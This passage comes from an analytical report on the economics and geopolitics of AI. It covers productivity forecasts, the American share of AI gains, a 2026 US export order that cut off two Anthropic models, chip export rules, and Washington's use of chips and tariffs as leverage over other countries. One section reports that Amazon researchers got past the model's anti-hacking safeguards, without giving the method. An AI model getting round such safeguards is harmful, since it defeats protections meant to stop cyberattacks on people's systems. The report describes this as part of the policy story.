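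The forecast may well be too low overall. The experiments behind it mostly tested people using chatbots, whereas AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves. Other economists whom Filippucci and colleagues cite expect between less than 0.1 and about 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and much faster growth if AI can do all human mental work. For comparison, computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. Europe gained much less because services such as retail adopted the technology slowly.

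None of the OECD scenarios includes the feedback that Davidson and Sytsma rely on, in which AI speeds up its own development. The forecast is therefore a reasonable guide if AI spreads like earlier technologies, but it is of little use for judging whether AI will do so.

### Uneven use

The OECD's low forecast for Latin America depends on estimates of how many firms use AI there. Filippucci and colleagues had no suitable survey for these countries, so they predicted adoption from things such as skills, data centres and internet access.

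Data from AI companies suggest that individuals there use AI a lot. The Decoder lists Brazil among ChatGPT's largest markets. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that more than one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia involved making or analysing media, an unusually high share. Some of that is surely work, such as designing an advertisement, but it is hard to tell how much income it creates.

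OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* uses the number of reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers as a proxy for how intensively people use AI, since harder questions usually need more of them. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as many of these tokens per person as the lagging ones. Among individuals, a typical heavy user used seven times as many as a typical user.

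A threefold gap is modest compared with existing income gaps between rich and poor countries. If foreigners can keep buying the same models, better worker training and organisation could probably close much of it. However, reasoning tokens are an imperfect measure, because a student uses many of them on difficult homework, while a company can save a lot of money with simple questions.

### The American share of the gains

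In January 2026, economists in the Trump White House asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrialising countries grew richer than the rest of the world. The paper calls AI's future effects uncertain and concentrates on what economists can already measure, such as investment, model performance and adoption. It also sets out the administration's aim of American dominance in AI, partly through technology exports.

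National incomes can diverge without any money passing between countries. If American firms adopt AI faster than German ones, American income grows faster without any payment from Germany. The United States could even receive most of the world's gains from AI this way.

The OECD's numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose the United States starts with 25 percent of world income and AI adds 0.95 points a year to its growth for ten years, the top of the range in the medium scenario. After ten years, American income is about 10 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The American share of the gains then depends on how much the rest of the world gains, and on how much of that gain it pays to American suppliers:

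| Average gain in the rest of the world | US share, no fees | US share, fees take a tenth of foreign gains | US share, fees take a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | 77% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.3 points a year | 52% | 57% | 68% |
| 0.5 points a year | 39% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.7 points a year | 31% | 38% | 54% |

(The table ignores growth from other causes and treats all suppliers as American.)

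Without fees, the United States gets more than half of the gains only if the rest of the world gains less than about 0.33 points a year on average. That seems unlikely in the medium scenario. At market exchange rates, China and India together produce about a fifth of world output. If they gain 0.7 points a year, the remaining countries would have to average less than about 0.2, which is near the bottom of the range for OECD countries. Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea are near the top.

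Fees can change that result. If the rest of the world gains 0.5 points a year, the American share is 39 percent without fees and 60 percent if suppliers take a third of foreign gains. A third is far above Nordhaus's average of 2.2 percent, so the 60 percent case requires unusual market power.

Even then, the United States gets most of a fairly small gain. In the top row of the table, where it receives 77 percent of the gains without charging any fees, its share of world income rises from 25 percent to less than 27 percent in ten years. Foreigners are about 1 percent richer than they would have been without AI.

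## What happened when Washington restricted models and chips

Foreigners still pay American AI developers very little relative to the size of the world economy. But a government can get leverage from a small trade if it can stop that trade quickly and the buyers have no equally good alternative. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and in November it changed the rules on who may put American AI chips in data centres abroad.

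### Three days on sale

Anthropic had restricted its strongest model before the government did. It initially judged Mythos too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In April, it gave a preview to a few companies, which could use the model to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic later expanded access to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

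On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners working on cyber defence could use it. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the bypass.

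At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to supply Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He imposed the requirement because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

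Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who isn't an American citizen or permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore covered a bank in Frankfurt, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

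The two sides still disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

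If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from Chinese or Russian intelligence. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and Rasser writes that it is unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's findings.

The order also came during a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the government could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity was a factor. Foreign customers may therefore have lost access largely because of a quarrel between Washington and an American company, and even a close alliance with the United States would not have protected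 them.

### How access came back

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Open to the public | Approved American organisations, others under discussion |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also let the approved organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

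Foreign partners still had to wait longer than American ones. On the day the requirement ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was coordinating with the government about access for the rest. The legal restriction had ended, but Anthropic had just lost its best products for 18 days and had good reason to ask first. OpenAI had also put a model through government reviews, which it called unsustainable, according to Axios.

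### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

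Shipping a chip to Shanghai is clearly an export. But when a German engineer asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answer goes abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law covers this exchange and finds the government's case novel and uncertain.

For users inside the United States, the case depends on the "deemed export" rule. If someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. The rule probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but an ordinary user never sees the weights, the design or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the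 rules.

The rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The same reasoning ought to apply to a model, even if the government argues that distillation makes access to it equivalent to a slow release.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, also considers the argument that an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself need a licence, because export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That could justify blocking particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered every use of the models, including translating a menu.

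Lutnick also applied the requirement to all foreigners, although one of the provisions he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The House of Representatives had apparently already seen a gap in the law. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The critics seem to have the stronger legal argument, at least for ordinary users.

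No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that uses Anthropic's models in its litigation software, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to strike down the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Four members of Congress had also sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They requested answers by 26 June, the day he began to relax the order.

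A weak legal case for an order does little to protect a foreign buyer. This order took effect the same evening and ended before a judge could rule. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but complied immediately.

Policy on access to models has since relied on nominally voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government 30 days of early access to new models, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such reviews are, because Anthropic had shown officials its model before release and worked with them on the risks, and the government still imposed export controls on the model.

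Washington could instead have put model weights on its list of controlled technologies. The Biden administration did so in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally deleted the category in November 2026. Listing the weights wouldn't have restricted ordinary users, because they never receive them. Another such cut-off would probably need another letter like Lutnick's or a new law.

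### Who made concessions

The reports of Lutnick's letters and Anthropic's account mention no demand on any foreign government. The concessions on record all came from Anthropic. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks (ways around those safeguards), show them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide significant computing power for testing and research.

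The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Representatives of several members approached Lutnick there about a "trusted partners" scheme that would have exempted certain countries or companies from the ban, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

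If the ban had lasted, someone would have had to decide which countries counted as trusted under the scheme, giving Washington an obvious opportunity to set conditions. But the Commerce Department lifted the ban for everyone two weeks later, and the allies got Fable 5 back without any known payment. The episode confirms that the US government can cut off a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the government can get anything from other countries by doing so, because it apparently didn't try.

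The order was also a mild test of how much a cut-off can hurt. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, and foreign customers could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the German machine-tool maker would have gained 70 euros per task with Fable 5 and gains 62 with Opus 4.8. The order then cost it 8 euros per task for 18 days. If Washington had cut off every American model and the best Chinese one gave the firm 45 euros per task, it would have lost 25 euros per task for as long as the order lasted. The theory of coercion is about something closer to this second case, which nobody has yet observed.

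### What the shutdown cost American firms

Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 comes to about $120 million of revenue a day, or $2.2 billion over 18 days. If foreign customers still provided a third of that, about $700 million came from abroad. The actual loss must have been far smaller, because the older models stayed on sale and had produced nearly all of Anthropic's revenue before 9 June.

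Investors worried more about the order's effect on future sales. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought anything more than a temporary interruption would be bad for American technology firms. The order also came only days after Anthropic had filed plans for its stock-market listing.

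Anthropic's later sales show no sign of a mass departure of customers. By the end of October, its revenue was running at roughly 1.8 times the rate it had expected for the second quarter. But that total doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones, and it can't show how much faster sales abroad would have grown without the shutdown.

The restrictions also hurt American users. Legion, an American company, lost access, as did the security teams that used the models to find flaws in their own systems. Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The harm to Americans came partly from the way Lutnick wrote the order. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving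 them. Developers that start checking identities to prevent distillation would also become able to verify nationality, so a future order would do less harm to the United States.

### How allies reacted

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected reactions from several European countries. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government might switch off overnight. Others called for a European champion or for pooling computing power with other middle powers.

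The German Marshall Fund describes the allied reaction as mixed. While some blamed Washington, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his own country for putting AI safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

Most of this is weak evidence that buyers will leave. Politicians who already wanted European AI had reason to mention the shutdown, and the European Commission had published its plan for technological independence nine days before the shutdown. A remark by Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, seems more informative. She told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence on American technology "but never really felt" it. In the earlier calculation about building a substitute, the order may have raised governments' estimate of the chance of a cut-off without changing how much harm one would do.

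Americans made similar criticisms. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, like Muhaj and Kennedy, fears that such controls could drive customers away. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order treated allies as adversaries. It adds that Washington can't expect other countries to adopt a full set of American AI products while it withholds the best models from all foreigners. CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic relations, says that Chinese competitors were meanwhile gaining ground.

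### From tiers of countries to a list of five

Controls on chips have a firmer legal basis because chips are physical goods. The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips many of them could buy.

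Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the old rule still applied.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the old one. Like the June letter, it is partly about remote use. Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Now anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it provides a significant amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold, which covers all the sites that an operator links together,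 is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022.

The new rule largely avoids the problem that made the June letter so doubtful, because it requires a licence to export or transfer the chips, and its basic design doesn't depend on treating a rental as an export. Morrison Foerster still finds some of the department's statements about earlier rentals contestable. The requirement also applies after the sale. If an operator in a third country later transfers the chips for use by Chinese customers above the threshold, that transfer needs a licence, even if the operator never dealt with an American company.

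Chips that are already running are still hard to take back. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Washington is therefore threatening to withhold the next generation of chips. That matters a great deal to a growing cloud company, but it would take far longer to have an effect than Lutnick's letter did.

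The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, none of which is under an arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on to other countries. Sales to a qualifying company are exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter only has to report them.

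### Who will own the data centres?

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one both want to build a data centre in Malaysia. The American company can order its chips immediately, but the Malaysian company must first apply for a licence, and Washington may take months to decide, attach conditions or refuse. A customer who needs computing power by a certain date will probably sign with the American company, even at a slightly higher price. A Japanese or French cloud company would face the same disadvantage.

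The exemption could therefore move income to American owners without stopping construction. Suppose the data centre sells $170 million of computing a year. As in the earlier German example, it spends 80 of every 170 dollars on imported chips and 50 on electricity, buildings and staff, and the remaining 40 are profit, which the host country taxes at 25 percent:

| $ million a year | Malaysian owner | American owner | Nobody builds it |
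|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian GDP | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Malaysian GNI | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Profit after tax for the American owner | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Malaysia loses less than the $30 million difference in GNI, because its investors still have the money they would have put into the data centre. If that is $300 million and they can earn 8 percent on it elsewhere, they get $24 million a year and lose $6 million. A chip shortage would make the loss larger, because data centres can charge more when computing is scarce. The table also leaves out what the workers and power stations could produce if nobody built the data centre, so it overstates Malaysia's loss in that case.

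A Malaysian company might also keep part of the business by owning the land and building while an American cloud company owns the chips. It would then earn rent, which is safer than owning the chips but probably less profitable if demand for computing keeps rising.

This is an inference from how the exemption works. The rule has been in force for just over two weeks, and the Commerce Department is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. If the department approves licences quickly, ownership may hardly change. There is also a plausible security reason to treat American companies differently, since the government can investigate and punish them more easily than foreign firms if chips go missing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the purpose as closing a loophole and says the department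 still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business.

Not all American companies benefit. The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local cloud companies in the five countries. Nvidia gains little from it, because it earns about the same on a chip whoever owns the data centre. It also loses a sale whenever a foreign buyer fails to get a licence and no American company takes that buyer's place.

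## What the United States has asked other countries for

The June shutdown cut off foreign customers without any known demand on their governments. In other cases since 2023, Washington has asked governments for money, for help against China, or for changes to their tax and technology laws. These are the main ones:

| Country | What Washington wanted | Main lever | What it got | What happened next |
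|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A share of chip sales | AI chips | 15 percent, later 25 | Few chips seem to have shipped |
| UAE | A break with Chinese suppliers | AI chips | The AI firm G42 agreed | G42 got American chips |
| UAE | Investment in American data centres | AI chips | A promise to match its own data centres | First licences in October 2025 |
| Qatar | Security controls, perhaps investment | AI chips | Security controls | Chip deal runs through 2028 |
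| Japan, South Korea | Investment | Tariffs | Pledges of $550 billion and $350 billion | Japan's first projects in February 2026 |
| Malaysia | Support for export controls, no digital tax | Tariffs | Both, in October 2025 | New chip restrictions in November 2026 |
| Canada | An end to its digital tax | Tariffs | Canada dropped the tax | Higher tariffs a month later |
| More than 140 countries | An exemption from the global minimum tax | A retaliatory tax | Most of the exemption | Agreed in January 2026 |
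| European Union | Looser digital rules | Tariffs | Promises to discuss them | More fines, then American visa bans |
| Britain | Changes to food standards and digital policy | A suspended technology agreement | No known change in 2025 | Britain joined a new American declaration |

AI chips were the main lever in four of these ten cases and tariffs in another four. None of the ten involved a threat to withhold a frontier model. The list isn't a random sample, though, and some levers are hard to separate. Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states also rely on the United States for defence, which may have influenced them even if nobody mentioned it.

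The United States used chip licences to obtain investment, security controls and a break with Chinese suppliers, but it obtained changes to tax policy through threats against trade or investment. One likely reason for the difference is that almost every country sells a lot to the United States, while only a few want hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025, the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The deal brought in very little. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, the main chip covered, and Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October, 15 percent of which is about $7.5 million.

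In December, President Trump offered to allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a 25 percent share of the revenue. These chips have to pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, and in January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on them when they enter the country. He probably chose an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

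The Commerce Department then approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports these figures from records that a House committee released in November. If the approved chips sold for $30,000 each, a price chosen only for illustration, the government would receive about $6.6 billion. But the records list the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia reportedly said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

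Even if the chips ship, the government's share doesn't necessarily come from China. If Nvidia still sells a chip for $30,000 and pays $7,500 to the Treasury, the money comes from Nvidia's shareholders. The Chinese buyer bears the whole cost only if the price rises to $40,000, which leaves Nvidia with $30,000 after the 25 percent charge. Chinese companies have alternatives, which limit how far Nvidia can raise the price.

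### Chips and the Gulf states

The Emirati company G42 is the clearest case of American leverage over AI changing a foreign firm's behaviour. G42 had close ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, and American officials worried that it might pass technology to China. In October 2023, the United States extended its licensing requirements for chip exports to much of the Middle East. In December, G42's chief executive said the company couldn't work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that both governments supported.

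This concession seems to have lasted. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. A year later, the UAE signed an American-led declaration aimed at stopping unauthorised transfers of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). G42 gave up suppliers and investments, but it got a rich partner and better chips than China could offer. It is less clear that the UAE is better off than it was in 2022, before it needed a licence. Washington created the restriction and then eased it for a company that had accepted its terms, much as it did with tariffs elsewhere.

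The UAE also made the investment pledge most directly tied to chips. According to a White House fact sheet from May 2025, it committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the first chip licences under the agreement had followed specific Emirati plans for matching investment.

A promise to invest costs much less than its headline value, because the investor owns what it builds. If an Emirati fund puts $10 billion into an American data centre that returns 7 percent a year, when it could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, the promise costs it $100 million a year. The data centre adds to American GDP, but its profit belongs to the UAE, the reverse of the earlier Frankfurt example. The United States therefore gains mainly construction, tax revenue and computing power on its own soil, whereas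 a country that wanted to capture the income from AI would normally prefer to own the data centres itself.

Qatar reached a similar agreement in November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), it allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.) Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. If those companies also own the chips, much of the profit will go to the United States. Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department will monitor compliance.

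The department said in its announcement that the chip deal "follows" an economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, that Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025. It did not call the investment a condition of the chip deal. The $1.2 trillion figure is hard to take literally, since it is more than five times Qatar's annual output. The specific deals the White House listed when it first announced the partnership came to about $243 billion, including $96 billion for Boeing aircraft. Qatar gets the aircraft for that $96 billion, so it would be wrong to count the purchase as a payment for access to AI.

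### Investment from Japan and South Korea

The United States used tariffs to get larger and more costly promises from Japan and South Korea. Japan had faced a 27.5 percent American tariff on its cars, up from 2.5 percent before April 2025. In return for a rate of 15 percent, it promised to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States, in fields such as chips, energy and AI. Under a memorandum signed that September, the two countries will split the cash from each project equally until Japan has received an agreed sum, after which the United States will get 90 percent. Japan can decline to fund a project, but the United States can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

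Suppose Japan finances a $10 billion power plant that earns $1.2 billion a year. An ordinary owner would keep all of those earnings, but Japan would get $600 million a year at first and $120 million a year later. If the projects go ahead and make money, these terms will transfer far more income to the United States than the Emirati promise does. The first three projects, announced in February 2026, came to about $36 billion. Most of that was for a gas-fired power plant in Ohio, so part of the money may help supply electricity to American AI.

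South Korea promised $350 billion but refused to pay it up front in cash because it feared the effect on its currency. The November 2025 agreement limits cash investment to $200 billion, with no more than $20 billion in any year, and the other $150 billion is for shipbuilding. In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise the tariff back to 25 percent because the Korean parliament hadn't yet approved the deal.

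Japan and South Korea did better than if they had refused and paid the higher tariffs, but worse than before Washington raised the tariffs. The threat has since weakened, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind most of Trump's tariffs on individual countries didn't authorise them. The tariffs on cars rest on a different law, so both countries still had a strong reason to keep their promises.

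### Support against China

Washington has also asked countries to help enforce its restrictions on China. Malaysia signed a trade agreement in October 2025 that commits it to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining American controls, for example by selling what American firms are no longer allowed to sell. When the United States restricts imports for security reasons, Malaysia may have to adopt a measure with a similar effect. It also agreed not to impose a digital services tax, a tax on large internet companies' local revenue. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day.

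In return, Malaysia got an American tariff of 19 percent, with exemptions for some goods. It hasn't been a very good bargain. The tariff rested on the emergency law, so the Supreme Court would have removed it anyway. Then, in November 2026, the Commerce Department put Malaysia on the list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips, despite Malaysia's promise to support American export controls.

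On 15 November, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which promises to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The same day, the Commerce Department released its chip rule, which also lists Singapore.

The San Francisco Declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a group that the State Department started in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. By June 2026 the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). The declaration has only ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are both important in chip-making, are not among them. Their absence may be weak evidence of their views, since the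 signing took place at a retreat for the group's founders.

So far the signatories have conceded little. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It sets up five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, and leaves open how governments will carry out their promises. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten countries of blockading the AI supply chain, but nothing in the declaration yet amounts to a blockade.

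The benefits to members are also uncertain. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the group, calls it a "two-way street". He points to a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The State Department also announced a $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also found that the Panama project's public listing showed zero total funding, though it warns that this doesn't prove there was no money.

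### Digital taxes

The first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due on 30 June 2025. The tax would have charged large internet companies 3 percent of their revenue from Canadian users, going back to 2022. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, Canada announced plans to drop it.

Canada had good reason to give way. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of the roughly C$600 billion of goods Canada sells the United States each year. In the model of coercion described earlier, the cost of meeting the demand was far below the value of keeping access to the American market. A threat to withhold American AI would have put much less pressure on Canada, because Canadian spending on American AI is much smaller than Canada's exports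 to the United States.

The talks resumed, but Canada got little else for its concession. In August, Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the existing North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. In October he ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario. India had also dropped a tax on foreign online advertising, one day before Trump announced his worldwide tariffs in April 2025, but the tariffs still applied to India.

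The dispute over the global minimum tax affected far more countries. A 2021 plan calls for large multinationals to pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country. If an American company makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, its tax is $10 million below the minimum. If neither that country nor the United States collects the difference, the plan lets other countries where the company operates, such as Germany, collect it.

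American negotiators wanted to rule out that last possibility for American companies. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair. The G7 agreed in June to exempt American corporate groups from much of the plan, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026, the more than 140 countries that negotiate tax rules through the OECD accepted the exemption. In the example, Germany can no longer claim any of the $10 million, though the low-tax country still can.

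This was probably the most valuable change in foreign tax rules that Washington obtained, and it covers American companies in every industry. It will matter more for AI if the developers become very profitable. The other countries kept the minimum tax for their own companies and avoided the retaliatory tax, but they gained nothing new.

### European rules and the British agreement

The European Union is the clearest example of a partial refusal. American officials have repeatedly called its digital rules unfair to American companies. They object mainly to the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which makes platforms deal with illegal content. In August 2025, after Trump had threatened a 30 percent tariff, the two sides published a joint statement that set most tariffs at 15 percent. The EU promised to address "unjustified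 digital trade barriers" but didn't agree to change either law.

The European Union kept enforcing its digital rules, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. The US government threatened to retaliate against European service companies, and later that month it barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

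The effect of American pressure on the EU's AI rules is less clear. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Washington had criticised the act, but so had many European companies, and the technical standards that firms needed weren't ready. The delay might well have happened without American pressure.

In the joint statement, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States was using tariffs to sell AI chips, rather than withholding chips to get something else, as the theory of coercion would predict. European data centres would probably have bought many of those chips anyway, so the EU may have given up very little by making the promise. But each purchase makes a later threat to withhold chips more serious.

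South Korea made a more definite promise about its digital laws. It agreed in November 2025 that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. Even there, the pressure came from the tariff on Korean cars.

The United States and Britain signed a non-binding agreement in September 2025 to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, but the United States suspended it in December. Reports at the time mentioned American frustration with Britain's food standards, online content rules and 2 percent digital services tax. This is the British case that Leicht cites.

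The suspension put mild pressure on Britain. British companies could still buy American chips and use American models, and the government lost only a framework for joint projects. Britain didn't change its food standards or drop the tax in response that year. It signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, so the quarrel didn't end its cooperation with Washington on AI.

### The American AI Exports Program

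The American AI Exports Program, which the administration now calls the American SI Exports Program, is meant to attract buyers instead of threatening them. It follows a July 2025 executive order. Groups of companies assemble packages of American AI, which US diplomats offer to foreign governments and businesses. Each package must cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

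The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets terms that keep most of the business with American companies:

| Part of the package | Normal requirement |
|---|---|
| Lead company | American, with no foreign parent |
| Hardware | At least 51 percent American content by value |
| AI model | Owner at least 51 percent American |
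| Local partners | Allowed, unless Chinese or from another country of concern |

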